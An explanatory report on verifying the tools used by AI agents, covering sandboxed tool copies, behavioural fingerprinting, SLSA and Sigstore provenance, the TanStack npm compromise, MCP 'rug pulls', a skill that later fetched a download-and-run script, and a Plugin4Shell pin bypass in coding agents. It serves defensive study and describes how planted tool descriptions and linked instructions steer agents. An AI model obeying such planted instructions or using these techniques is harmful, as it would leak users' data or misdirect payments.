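The last row is the method Aun and colleagues propose. The company keeps a clean running copy of the tool that never receives user data. For each call, the system makes new copies of it, gives each one only the data that its destination may see, and discards them afterward. Hidden code still runs, but a copy that talks to the text-recognition service has the invoice but not the salary sheet. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool. A call that needed three copies took about 97 milliseconds.

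Inspecting the releases in advance was much less effective. Once the hidden code was obscured, an automated scan flagged only 1 of the 52 releases. A short trial run with decoys flagged 28.

The finding of zero leaks calls for some caution, because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and detected leaks by looking for markers they had planted. They also prove that the method prevents such leaks, assuming the copies are properly confined, the original is clean and the company has labelled its data correctly. The proof does not cover signals that hidden code might send through the timing of its requests.

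The method deals only with leaks, which is a more important limit for the accounts agent. A signed `send_payment` that sent money to the wrong account through the bank's approved address would not count as a leak. The company also cannot make clean copies of a tool that runs on the provider's machines. It can only control what data it sends there and treat every reply as potentially confidential.

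Signatures are still useful in such cases because they show whose key signed the harmful code. That may deter an established firm with a reputation to lose, but it will do little against a thief with a stolen key or a shell company that plans to disappear.

### Identifying a tool by its behaviour

A company could instead check whether a tool still behaves like the one it approved. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a trusted tool's answers to a bank of up to 512 test inputs. Before the agent uses a tool, the system sends it a secret selection of these inputs and compares its answers with the record. If the answers differ too much, or if two tools are too similar to tell apart, the system makes no choice.

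In a test with eight impostors that copied the genuine tool's description, methods based on descriptions did little better than choosing at random among the nine tools. ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases.

If an impostor answers differently on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests reveal at least one difference is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it differs on 5% of inputs, 32 tests will expose it about 81% of the time. But if a fraudulent tool misbehaves on only one input in 10,000, such as payments to one particular supplier, even 512 tests will expose it only about 5% of the time.

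Chen and colleagues also replaced some of an agent's tools with altered versions. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools with altered behaviour that no stored test covered. The benchmark rated every task a success in all conditions, so its success ratings did not reveal the wrong values.

The check can also reject legitimate tools. Over eleven weeks, the answers from 7 of 59 real tools changed without a change in version number. None of the seven showed evidence of malice, and three were weather tools whose answers changed with the weather.

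ProbeID compares only a tool's responses, so it would not detect the leaks that Aun and colleagues studied if the tool kept returning the right answers. It would also miss a tool that was already malicious when first recorded, because the tool would match its own record. Testing `send_payment` is harder because each test would move money unless the provider offered a test mode, and a dishonest provider could make the tool behave well in that mode. Even a perfect match does not identify the provider, so investigators would still need a signature to determine who was responsible.

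### Endorsement by the company that uses the tool

Agyemang and colleagues designed Cartograph so that the organisation that deploys the agent has its own language model write a new description of every tool, and signs the result. The agent describes its task to Cartograph, which searches these signed descriptions and returns a shortlist. The search doesn't use the provider's wording, so a provider can't get its tool shortlisted by describing it as "officially verified".

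They tested the search on 22 servers with 374 tools, using descriptions from a fixed template rather than a language model. The right tool was among the first five results for 81.6% of 49 test queries, compared with 59.2% for a simple keyword search. When they mixed in language-model descriptions for the 119 tools on seven of the servers, the figure fell to 77.6%, because tools on the servers with richer descriptions displaced those on the others in the results. They wrote the queries themselves, so all these figures may be too high. Routing a call through the system added about 5 milliseconds.

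The protection has a gap, because the company's model may use the provider's description as a hint. If the provider falsely claims that a tool only reads data, the model could repeat the claim in different words in the new description, which the company then signs. Somebody would have to test the tool or read its code to find out. Agyemang and colleagues accept that a signed description does not show that the tool is harmless.

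The signature shows who is responsible for a tool's description. If the accounts agent chooses a bad tool because of a misleading description, the finance manager can see that the company itself approved the wording. The signature is less useful to other companies because Cartograph assumes a single operator. A second company could rely on the first one's descriptions only if the two had a way to exchange and revoke keys.

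## How the tool was made: SLSA attestations and Sigstore

The payment firm's programmers write source code, which other people can read and review, and a build turns that code into the file that customers install. In a typical build, a computer fetches the source code and the outside libraries it depends on, translates or bundles them into a package, and runs some tests.

Code is signed after a package is built, so the signature is valid even if somebody tampered with the package a minute earlier. Attackers exploited this at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, by getting into its build system and adding malicious code during each build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that about 18,000 organisations downloaded the resulting updates, all with trusted signatures. Reviewing the source code would not have helped, because the malicious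 code was never in it.

Evidence about a build has to come from the system that ran it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification for what that evidence should contain and how hard it should be to forge.

### What a build record contains

An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, a general framework for securing the steps of software production. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files by their hashes, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. The claim might be that somebody reviewed the code or scanned it for known flaws. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching the statement to a different file.

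For builds, SLSA defines a predicate called provenance. For version 4.2 of `send_payment`, its main fields might look like this:

| Field | Example | How a verifier uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The package's name and hash | Compares the hash with that of the file it received |
| `builder` | A hosted build service | Decides how far to trust the other fields |
| `buildType` | "Run the build script in a repository" | Interprets the parameters correctly |
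| `externalParameters` | The repository's address and the branch `main` | Compares them with the expected values |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The exact version of the source, and the libraries used | Checks the ingredients, as far as the list goes |
| `metadata` | Run number, start and finish times | Finds the right logs after an incident |

The external parameters need particular care because whoever starts the build can set them. An attacker could run the genuine build service on a doctored copy of the source code. The record would be accurate, so a verifier could detect the fraud only by comparing the repository address in the record with the firm's real one.

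SignPath, a code-signing company, notes in its documentation that the record doesn't explicitly name the publisher. Users of open-source software can compare the repository's address with the project's known one, but customers of a commercial vendor still need an ordinary code signature. The format also doesn't directly record a build's use of caches, which store files from earlier builds to save time, so the verifier has to trust the builder to keep them clean.

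According to the SLSA specification, provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". A verifier first checks the signature against a list of keys that it trusts for each builder, so it won't accept Google's signature on the provenance of a GitHub build. It then checks that the file's hash matches the subject and that the source and parameters are the expected ones. In the attack on Codecov, a software-testing company, an intruder used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the real one. These checks would have exposed the attack because no proper build had produced the malicious file.

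### Three levels of trust in the build

A correctly filled-in record may still be false. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* describes the record's format as a contract for exchanging evidence, not a way of generating it. SLSA's *Build* track therefore grades the system that produces the record. Each level includes the requirements of the level below it.

| Level | What it adds | What it protects against |
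|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | The build generates provenance that identifies the package and describes how it was made | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of the source |
| Build L2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

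At SLSA Level 1, the record needs no signature, so anyone can forge it. Level 2 requires a signature that customers can verify, but according to the specification, a deliberate attack may still be easy. At Level 3, an attacker would have to exploit a flaw that most adversaries lack the ability to exploit.

According to the SLSA project, customers at Level 2 have to trust every developer who can influence the build, whereas at Level 3 they trust the platform. A dishonest employee of the platform could therefore still defeat Level 3. A draft SLSA track is meant to help people detect tampering with the core components of build environments.

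A package's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. A Level 3 version of `send_payment` could contain a library that somebody built on a laptop, and even at Level 3 the list of dependencies need not be complete. This is deliberate, because hardly any project could start if all its dependencies had to reach a level first.

### Signing with a key that lasts minutes

In the 2017 study of signed malware by Kim and colleagues, stolen keys were the most common problem. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids keeping a key that a thief could steal. Suppose the payment firm releases version 4.2 using a workflow, an automated script that runs on GitHub's build service.

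1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs this short message, which names the repository, workflow and branch and expires within minutes.
2. Software in the workflow creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
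4. The software signs the attestation with the private key, then discards the key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. This is a public record to which people can add entries, but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed. Rekor returns proof that it has logged the entry.
6. The customer's computer checks that the certificate leads back to Sigstore's trust root and names the expected workflow, and that the signature matches. It also checks that the log includes the entry and that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

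An attacker who breaks in later will find no signing key to steal. Enyedi reports that the design also greatly reduces the work of managing keys. As in ordinary code signing, the signature remains valid after its certificate expires.

The identity check in the last step is essential because an attacker can obtain a valid Fulcio certificate for their own repository. An attacker who gets into the genuine workflow while it is running can do better by using the workflow's own token.

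### How to prove that an entry is in the log

A log might contain a billion entries, too many for a customer's computer to download before each check. Transparency logs solve this with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

In a log with eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This gives four hashes. The software repeats the pairing to get two hashes, then one, called the root, which the log's operator signs.

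To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: that of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The customer's computer hashes C, then hashes the result together with the hash of D. It hashes that result with the joint hash of A and B, and then hashes the new result with the joint hash of E to H. If the final result equals the signed root, C is in the log. To fake the proof, somebody would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

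Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. For a log with *n* entries, the proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes, which is 10 for a thousand entries, 20 for a million, and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries takes 960 bytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for a list of all the hashes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing one root to the customer and another to everyone else. Outside monitors can catch this by comparing the roots they receive. They can also ask for a similar short proof that each new root extends the previous one without changing earlier entries.

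The payment firm can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. But the log does not filter out malicious software, so a harmful release gets the same proof of inclusion as a genuine one.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a collection of free JavaScript libraries distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. One of them receives over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. TanStack released its packages through a GitHub workflow, using an identity token that authorised publication on npm and allowed Sigstore to sign the provenance.

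On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack's own account, written by Tanner Linsley the same day and reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, traces the attack to three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough on its own.

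That morning, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, which anyone can do. An automatic check ran the code before anyone had approved it, with more access than a stranger's code should have. The code left altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.

Nearly eight hours later, the maintainers accepted two unrelated changes, and each started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code obtained the workflow's identity token and published the malicious packages directly. Nobody had stolen a password or long-lived key from TanStack. The project's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the attacker published under the project's genuine identity.

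The malware searched each infected machine for credentials and used any publishing rights it found to infect other packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. The victims included Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The incident affected the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

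Such malware can also threaten agents directly. Unit 42 found that an April version of the worm collected configuration files for Claude and MCP. These files can contain the credentials an agent uses to call its tools, so whoever steals them might be able to make the same calls.

Outside researchers noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. TanStack had no alerts of its own and admits it was lucky. The malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easy to notice, and a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages itself, because npm does not allow this when other packages depend on them.

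### Did Level 3 fail?

Every malicious package came with a cryptographically valid attestation that correctly named the builder, repository, workflow and branch. Unit 42 described the attack as the first documented case of a worm publishing npm packages with valid "SLSA Build Level 3 provenance", which would mean that the highest build level had failed to prevent it.

In reply, the SLSA project pointed out that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A Level 3 platform must prevent one build from planting false entries in another's cache, influencing a later build's environment, or reaching the platform's secrets. The TanStack attack broke all three rules, so a platform that enforced them would have stopped it.

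The specification supports the project's answer, though the project has an obvious interest in defending its levels. Level 3 explicitly bans cache poisoning. Each verifier also determines the level from both the attestation and its own table of the highest level at which it trusts each builder, so those who reported "Level 3" credited the builder with isolation it did not have.

A company that required Level 3 would have rejected the malicious TanStack releases, but also the genuine ones, because both had Level 2 provenance. Projects on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by handing the build to a shared workflow that they don't write. Customers then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

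TanStack has since removed the risky kind of automatic check. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, it admitted it had been careless, because GitHub had warned about the problem for years. GitHub closed the direct route into the shared cache on 26 June, as reported in trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

### When the source code is malicious

Level 3 shows that the platform faithfully built the code it received. No build attestation can show that this was the code its authors intended, and later attackers took advantage of that.

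On 1 June 2026, somebody used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. Unit 42 reports that the company's own workflows then built and published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance. Stricter isolation would probably not have helped, because the malicious code was already in the repositories the platform built from.

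In August, a worm called ChainDrop infected 2,234 versions of 444 packages and reached 12 organisations in under four hours. These figures come from the security firm SafeDep, as cited in Harness' *ChainDrop npm Worm Shows Why Valid Provenance Is Not Enough* (2026). Some infected releases had valid provenance because malicious source or workflow files had entered a legitimate build. Harness sells products for this problem, but its explanation matches the SLSA project's own account of what provenance does not cover.

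Version 1.2 of the specification tries to fill this gap with SLSA's *Source* track, which covers how changes get into the source code:

- **Source L1:** The organisation keeps its code in a version control system, which gives every revision a unique identifier.
- **Source L2:** The system preserves the history and issues provenance for each new revision, with a record of who changed what and when.
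- **Source L3:** The system continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, such as a requirement that tests pass, and provides evidence that it did so.
- **Source L4:** Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

If Red Hat's customers had been able to require Source Level 4 evidence for each package, they would probably have rejected the malicious ones, because the code had skipped review. Review also matters for tools that move money. A contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added code that redirected funds to the contractor's own account, and SLSA suggests that a second reviewer could have caught the change.

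Reviewers can miss well-hidden code, though, and two colleagues can conspire. An organisation may also exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no single person can influence its identity or code alone. That condition suits a simple script that updates libraries. A coding agent might meet it too, but its behaviour also depends on the text it reads, which an attacker may have written.

### Deciding what to accept

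A company can set a policy that names the builder and source repository it expects for each package. Such a policy would reject a copy of `send_payment` built from an impostor's repository, however good its attestation was. But the SLSA project acknowledges that the malicious TanStack packages would have passed, because they came from the expected builder and repository.

Packages appeared on npm even though both workflow runs failed, which did look wrong. An alert for this combination could have revealed the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools do not check for it. An attacker who kept the tests working would not have triggered the alert.

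Checking every attestation is also a lot of work. If `send_payment` uses 200 libraries and each has three attestations, covering its source, its build and a scan for known flaws, the enforcement point would have to verify 600 attestations. With a verification summary, a trusted organisation checks them once and signs one statement that the package meets a certain standard. The enforcement point then checks only one signature and one hash.

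The summary is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. If that organisation had checked only signatures, builders and repositories, it would have approved the malicious TanStack packages too, and every customer who relied on its summary would have accepted them.

### Building the package again elsewhere

A build is reproducible if the same inputs always produce bit-for-bit identical output. Independent rebuilders can then check a package by building it on their own machines and comparing hashes, without relying on the original builder's record.

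Comparing the package with a clean build from the same source would have exposed the TanStack attack. The altered cache existed only in TanStack's own build system, so the two packages would have differed. Customers would have benefited only if they had waited for the comparison before installing, and waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting any one builder, the chance of corrupting three independent builders is one in a million. But if all three run the same flawed build software, one attack may succeed against all of them, which raises the chance to about 1%.

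Some builds are hard to reproduce, for instance because they write the current time into the package. Rebuilding closed-source software would require the payment firm to show its code to several outside organisations or maintain separate build systems itself. Rebuilding also does not help against malicious source code, because everyone would produce the same malicious package.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an even deeper problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The problem concerns compilers, which translate source code into a form that computers can run. Programmers normally build each new version of a compiler using an existing version.

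Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it adds a backdoor to the program that checks users' passwords, and copies the code that does this into each new version of the compiler. The attacker can then delete that code from the source, and new compilers built with the altered one will still contain it. Rebuilders who use this compiler will all get the same corrupted program, so their hashes will match.

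David Wheeler later developed a test for this, in which a second, unrelated compiler builds the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler builds the same source code again. If the final program is identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source, the source accounts for everything in it, unless both compilers contain the same trick. The test greatly reduces the risk but still relies on the second compiler. SLSA has a similar limit, because a verifier who traces each package's ingredients, and the tools that built them, must eventually stop at something without provenance.

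### A tool on somebody else's server

Many MCP servers are packages that customers install on their own computers, where all these checks can apply. But the accounts agent's `send_payment` runs on a hosting company's machines, and the agent sees only the tool's definition and replies. The company using the agent never receives the package, so its enforcement point has nothing to hash and compare with the attestation. The provider could present a valid attestation for version 4.2 while running an older version or a different program.

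The hosting company has the package, so it can check the provenance before it starts the program. Its customers have to trust that it does so, although they can ask for evidence. SLSA suggests that buyers write such requirements into contracts or ask for certification by an outside auditor. An auditor can examine how the hosting company installs software, but cannot confirm which program will handle a particular payment next month. A signed statement from the host about the version it runs would have the same weakness, though it would help to assign blame if it proved false.

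Some processors can provide stronger evidence by hashing a program as it starts and signing the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The company's client could request this signed hash before each payment and compare it with the hash in the build attestation. Apple uses a similar method for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from customers' devices. The devices send data only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log.

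This method makes the chip's manufacturer a trust root, and a hardware flaw could undermine the method. It also covers only the program the processor measured, not the data the program uses or the other systems it contacts. If somebody changes Harlan Paper's account number in the provider's database, the genuine `send_payment` will send the 480 euros to the wrong account. The finance manager could catch this by comparing the account number in the bank's records with the one on the supplier's contract.

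## When an action was offered, and whether it has changed since

A provenance record that was accurate when it was made can later become misleading. Suppose the payment firm publishes version 4.2 of `send_payment` on 2 March, the finance manager approves it on 9 March, and the accounts agent uses it on 14 September. The signature and timestamp from March will still pass their checks in September, even if the firm has since rewritten or withdrawn the tool, a thief has copied the signing key, or the manager has left the company.

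A recent date can be misleading too. If the firm publishes version 4.3 on 1 June, that version's record and date are genuine, but the manager has approved only 4.2. The enforcement point must therefore check when the provider offered the action, when somebody approved it, and whether the offer and the approval both still hold at the moment of use.

### How an approved tool can change

Security researchers call a malicious change to an approved tool a "rug pull". In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that fetches a picture and sets it as the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider or an intruder changes the server software so that it also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the client doesn't ask for approval again.

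In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) describe two variations. A server can revert to an older version with a known flaw, or expand a tool's powers so gradually that no single step looks important. They compared three benchmarks of attacks on MCP and found that none properly tests for such changes, so there is little evidence on how often clients would notice one.

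An MCP client can request the tool definitions again at any time, and whatever the server returns goes into the model's context. If the client doesn't compare the new definitions with the approved ones, a provider can add instructions to a description and the model will read them without new approval. A client that keeps its first copy of the definition avoids this, but the provider can still change the software it describes. Bhatt and colleagues report that clients typically don't verify the full definition again after a user approves the tool.

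### What the protocol now requires

The current revision of the MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, treats changes to definitions mostly as an efficiency question. According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers must now attach a `ttlMs` value to every list of tools, giving the number of milliseconds for which a client can treat the list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this as a complement to change notifications, which clients can also request. The client in the project's official Python software stores the list by default and reuses it until the time runs out.

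The provider chooses the `ttlMs` value and sends the notifications. If it sets `ttlMs` to 3,600,000 (one hour), an agent that makes 10 calls a minute could make 600 calls before its client sees a new definition. A notification would shorten the delay, but a provider that wants to hide a change won't send one.

Two other changes make definitions easier to compare. The list of tools no longer varies between connections, and servers should return the tools in a consistent order, so a client could hash the list and check whether the hash has changed. But the revision adds no requirement to sign definitions, number their versions or ask for new approval after a change. The official registry also leaves such checks to others.

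### Renewed approval after a change

ETDI, the signing scheme that Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, adds the missing steps. The client handles each signed definition as follows:

1. The client checks the signature and rejects the tool if it is invalid.
2. It looks for a version that the user approved earlier. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
3. If the version number is the same as before, the client compares the hash of the definition with the stored one and asks again if they differ.
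4. If the version number is higher, it asks again.
5. If the version number is lower, it logs a warning, and the client's own policy determines whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.
6. The client stores the version, hash and permissions as the approved ones.

In the simplified code that Bhatt and colleagues published, an older version that the policy lets through at the fifth step goes straight to the sixth, so the client records it as approved although nobody approved it. A provider could use this to bring back a version with a known flaw. Blocking older versions unless the user agrees would prevent this.

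A harder problem is that the signature covers only the tool's definition. The provider can include a hash of the tool's interface contract, which formally describes the requests its server accepts and the replies it gives, so that changing the contract also triggers a new approval. The wallpaper tool could still start uploading documents without a change to either its definition or its contract. ETDI requires a new version whenever a tool's functions change, but a dishonest provider can ignore that rule. The scheme would therefore catch the rug pull in its own motivating example only if the provider also changed something in the signed definition.

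Renewed approval also depends on what the user sees. In the published code, the client's question includes the tool's name and new version number, and the client passes along the new definition. The manager could judge the change better if the client showed the old and new text side by side.

### A signed record for each tool

Acharya and Gupta's design, from April 2026, has each server publish a tool attestation record, which they define as

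TAR(t) = Sign(H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t)).

Here *t* is the tool, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins items end to end. The server signs the joined items with its private key. The client makes four checks before each call.

| Part of the record | What it contains | How the client uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The server's signature on everything below | Verifies it with the server's public key |
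| H(def(t)) | A hash of the tool's definition | Compares the current definition's hash with the approved one |
| version(t) | The version number | Makes sure that it has not gone down |
| timestamp | A time supplied by the server | None of the four checks uses it |
| deps(t) | A hash of all the software the tool depends on | Compares it with hashes known to be good |

The version check handles the case ETDI leaves to policy. The dependency hash covers something ETDI's definitions don't, though for a hosted tool the customer has to trust the hash the server reports.

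The timestamp is the weakest part. The checks don't use it, and the server supplies it, so a dishonest server can record a false time. Acharya and Gupta also propose a public log of the records, which could limit backdating if it added its own time to each entry.

The design aims to guarantee that at every call, the current definition is identical to the one the user approved. That guarantee depends on where the client gets the current definition, because a client that reads it from an hour-old cache may be comparing the approved copy with itself. Acharya and Gupta have not built the system, and they acknowledge that a server could change its software without changing the description.

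### One hash for the whole set of tools

The hash in Zhou's certificate covers all of an agent's tools together. It comes from a skills manifest, which lists each tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions. Software sorts the entries and hashes the whole list, and the verifier repeats the calculation whenever the agent requests access.

A toy hash shows the effect of adding a tool. The numbers 12, 45 and 31 stand for the entries of `read_file`, `send_email` and `send_payment`. The hash starts at zero. For each tool in alphabetical order, it multiplies the running result by 10, adds the tool's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

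- `read_file` gives 12.
- `send_email` gives 120 + 45 = 165, which leaves 68.
- `send_payment` gives 680 + 31 = 711, which leaves 32.

The certificate therefore contains 32. If the agent now acquires `web_browser`, whose number is 58, the calculation continues with 320 + 58 = 378, leaving 87. Since 87 is not 32, the verifier denies access. Sorting matters because the same three tools in another order would usually give a different result. The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so it would miss about one change in 97. Zhou uses SHA-256, a standard function without this weakness.

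The agent loses access to everything the certificate covers, including `send_payment`, which has not changed. Access to unchanged tools is withdrawn because a new tool can make an old one more dangerous. For example, an agent that can read the payroll file could email it to someone once `send_email` is added.

The hash in each entry covers the source code of open-source tools but only the public name, version and input format of closed-source ones, so the certificate would stay valid if the payment firm changed its private software. If the agent's own software reports the current list, an intruder who controls that software can report the old one, so the enforcement point should compile the list itself from the tools it will connect.

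Zhou's design is also unclear about temporary changes. Suppose the agent adds the browser at 9:00, uses it, and removes it at 9:05. Under Zhou's formal property, access stays denied at all later times, but the published verification steps check only the current list, which matches again at 9:06. To achieve the formal property, the verifier would have to record the mismatch or revoke the certificate.

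### Instructions behind a link

A client can pin an exact version as well as a provider's key, but pinning a version protects only what its hash covers. A skill, a text file of instructions that a user installs for an agent, can become harmful even if its text does not change.

In June 2026, AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, demonstrated this with a skill of its own. The skill directed agents to install some software by following the instructions on a web page (The Hacker News, 2026). The page's address, which AIR controlled, at first led to genuine documentation, so scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA cleared the skill. After many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script.

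The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which counted the agents it had reached. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's count as about 26,000. The count is the company's own, but Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and attributes the trick's success to the time between the skill's review and its use.

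A record could cover the web page if it included a hash of the page's content. But documentation often changes for good reasons, and the page may link to others. It would be simpler to require authors to copy all instructions into the skill and to forbid agents from following instructions found elsewhere, though the model may not reliably obey the ban.

Attackers also add harmful content after a skill has gained users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) reports that attackers cloned skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though not every download necessarily led to a theft. If the attackers changed the skill files themselves, a pinned hash would have protected anyone who had approved the earlier version.

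### A pin that the agent did not check

Coding agents can install plugins, packages of extra tools and skills, from online marketplaces. A careful marketplace pins each plugin to a commit, a saved state of its source code identified by a 40-character hash in the version control system Git. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the company AIR in September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, four major coding agents, requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it.

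In one version of the attack, someone who controls a plugin's repository creates a branch, a separate line of development, and names it after the approved hash. Git then resolves the name to the branch, and the agent installs whatever code the branch contains. With automatic updates, the user doesn't have to click anything. The marketplace's record still shows the approved hash, so an investigator who relied on that record would conclude that the reviewed code was running.

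The attacker needs control of the repository, which may not be hard to get. AIR also reports that 925 skills already in use were open to takeover through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents.

A single comparison fixes this. After the download, the agent checks that it has the pinned commit and stops if it doesn't. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), as of 21 September Claude Code and Codex had fixes, Copilot had none, and Gemini CLI would not get one because it had been discontinued. AIR sells its own marketplace and advertises that its customers were safe, so it benefits from alarm about the others, but the two fixes support its main finding.

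### A fixed version with changing ingredients

Corelight, another security vendor, found that a correctly installed release can also change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one MCP server in the company's lab ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration, which named one exact release. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

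The server came with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. The program that launched the server ignored the file and fetched whatever versions the public registry offered at the time. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found a similar problem in the recommended installation methods for 23 of them.

The risk to any one machine is small, but it adds up across many machines. The lab's server got a new build about every two days, or 2,880 minutes. If a hijacked package stays on the registry for 20 minutes, the chance of a build during that time is about 20 in 2,880, or 0.7%. Among 1,000 such machines, about seven would install the package. Many of these servers hold their users' credentials, which the malicious code could use.

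Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It installed each one once from a lock file, turned off update checks, and launched the installed copy directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the lists of installed packages never changed. But when the team froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages, including some relevant to security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

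A company that pins everything avoids the risk of unknown new code but risks running old code with known flaws, unless somebody keeps reviewing and updating the pins. Docker, which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, pins each server to a commit and has AI agents review every proposed change before a person makes the final decision. Each review then serves many customers, though the code may contain instructions aimed at the agents reviewing it.

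### Timestamps, expiry and revocation

Even a timestamp from an independent authority cannot show that an offer still stands. The enforcement point could check by sending the provider a random number and asking it to sign the number together with the hash of its current definition of the action. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the signature must be newer than the request. The provider has to be online to answer, and a dishonest one can still sign the old definition while running new software.

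A verifier can check an expiry date without contacting anyone. If a thief steals a key at a random point in the life of a 90-day certificate, the certificate stays usable for another 45 days on average. With a one-day certificate, the average is 12 hours, but the company needs 365 renewals a year instead of about four. Renewal also has to include a real check, since a system that renews everything automatically would keep bad records valid.

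Both newer designs include time limits, with some gaps. Acharya and Gupta's enforcement point checks before each call that the agent's permission has not expired, but their tool records have no expiry date. Zhou's certificates have start and end dates, but the published verification steps don't include checking them against the current time. Any working version would need to add that check.

A revocation takes effect only when it reaches the enforcement point. Suppose the enforcement point downloads a list of revoked certificates every 5 minutes and the accounts agent makes 10 calls a minute. If the authority revokes the agent's certificate just after a download, up to 50 calls can still pass. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the average is 25. If all 50 calls are payments at the manager's limit of 1,000 euros, the company could lose 50,000 euros.

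The time it takes to notice the theft usually matters more. If it goes unnoticed for two hours, 1,200 calls pass before anyone revokes the certificate, and the old list then allows at most 50 more.

The enforcement point could query the authority before every call, which would remove most of the delay that the list causes. It then needs a rule for when the authority doesn't answer. If it lets calls through, a thief who can block the connection can keep using a revoked certificate. If it refuses them, a fault at the authority stops the company from paying anyone. A company might reasonably refuse payments during such a fault but let the agent continue reading invoices.

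## Under what authority an action is taken: capability tokens and delegation

Having the correct version of `send_payment` from the correct provider does not authorize the accounts agent to pay anyone. The finance manager has to grant that authority, and the enforcement point has to check that it covers the particular payment. Many computer systems check only whether the program making the request may perform that type of action. An accident in the 1970s shows how this looser check can fail.

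### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned the name gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

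The compiler acted on behalf of both Tymshare and the customer. It used Tymshare's permission to carry out the customer's request, and it could not specify to the operating system whose permission to use. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers might have had a right to write there. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two permissions, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

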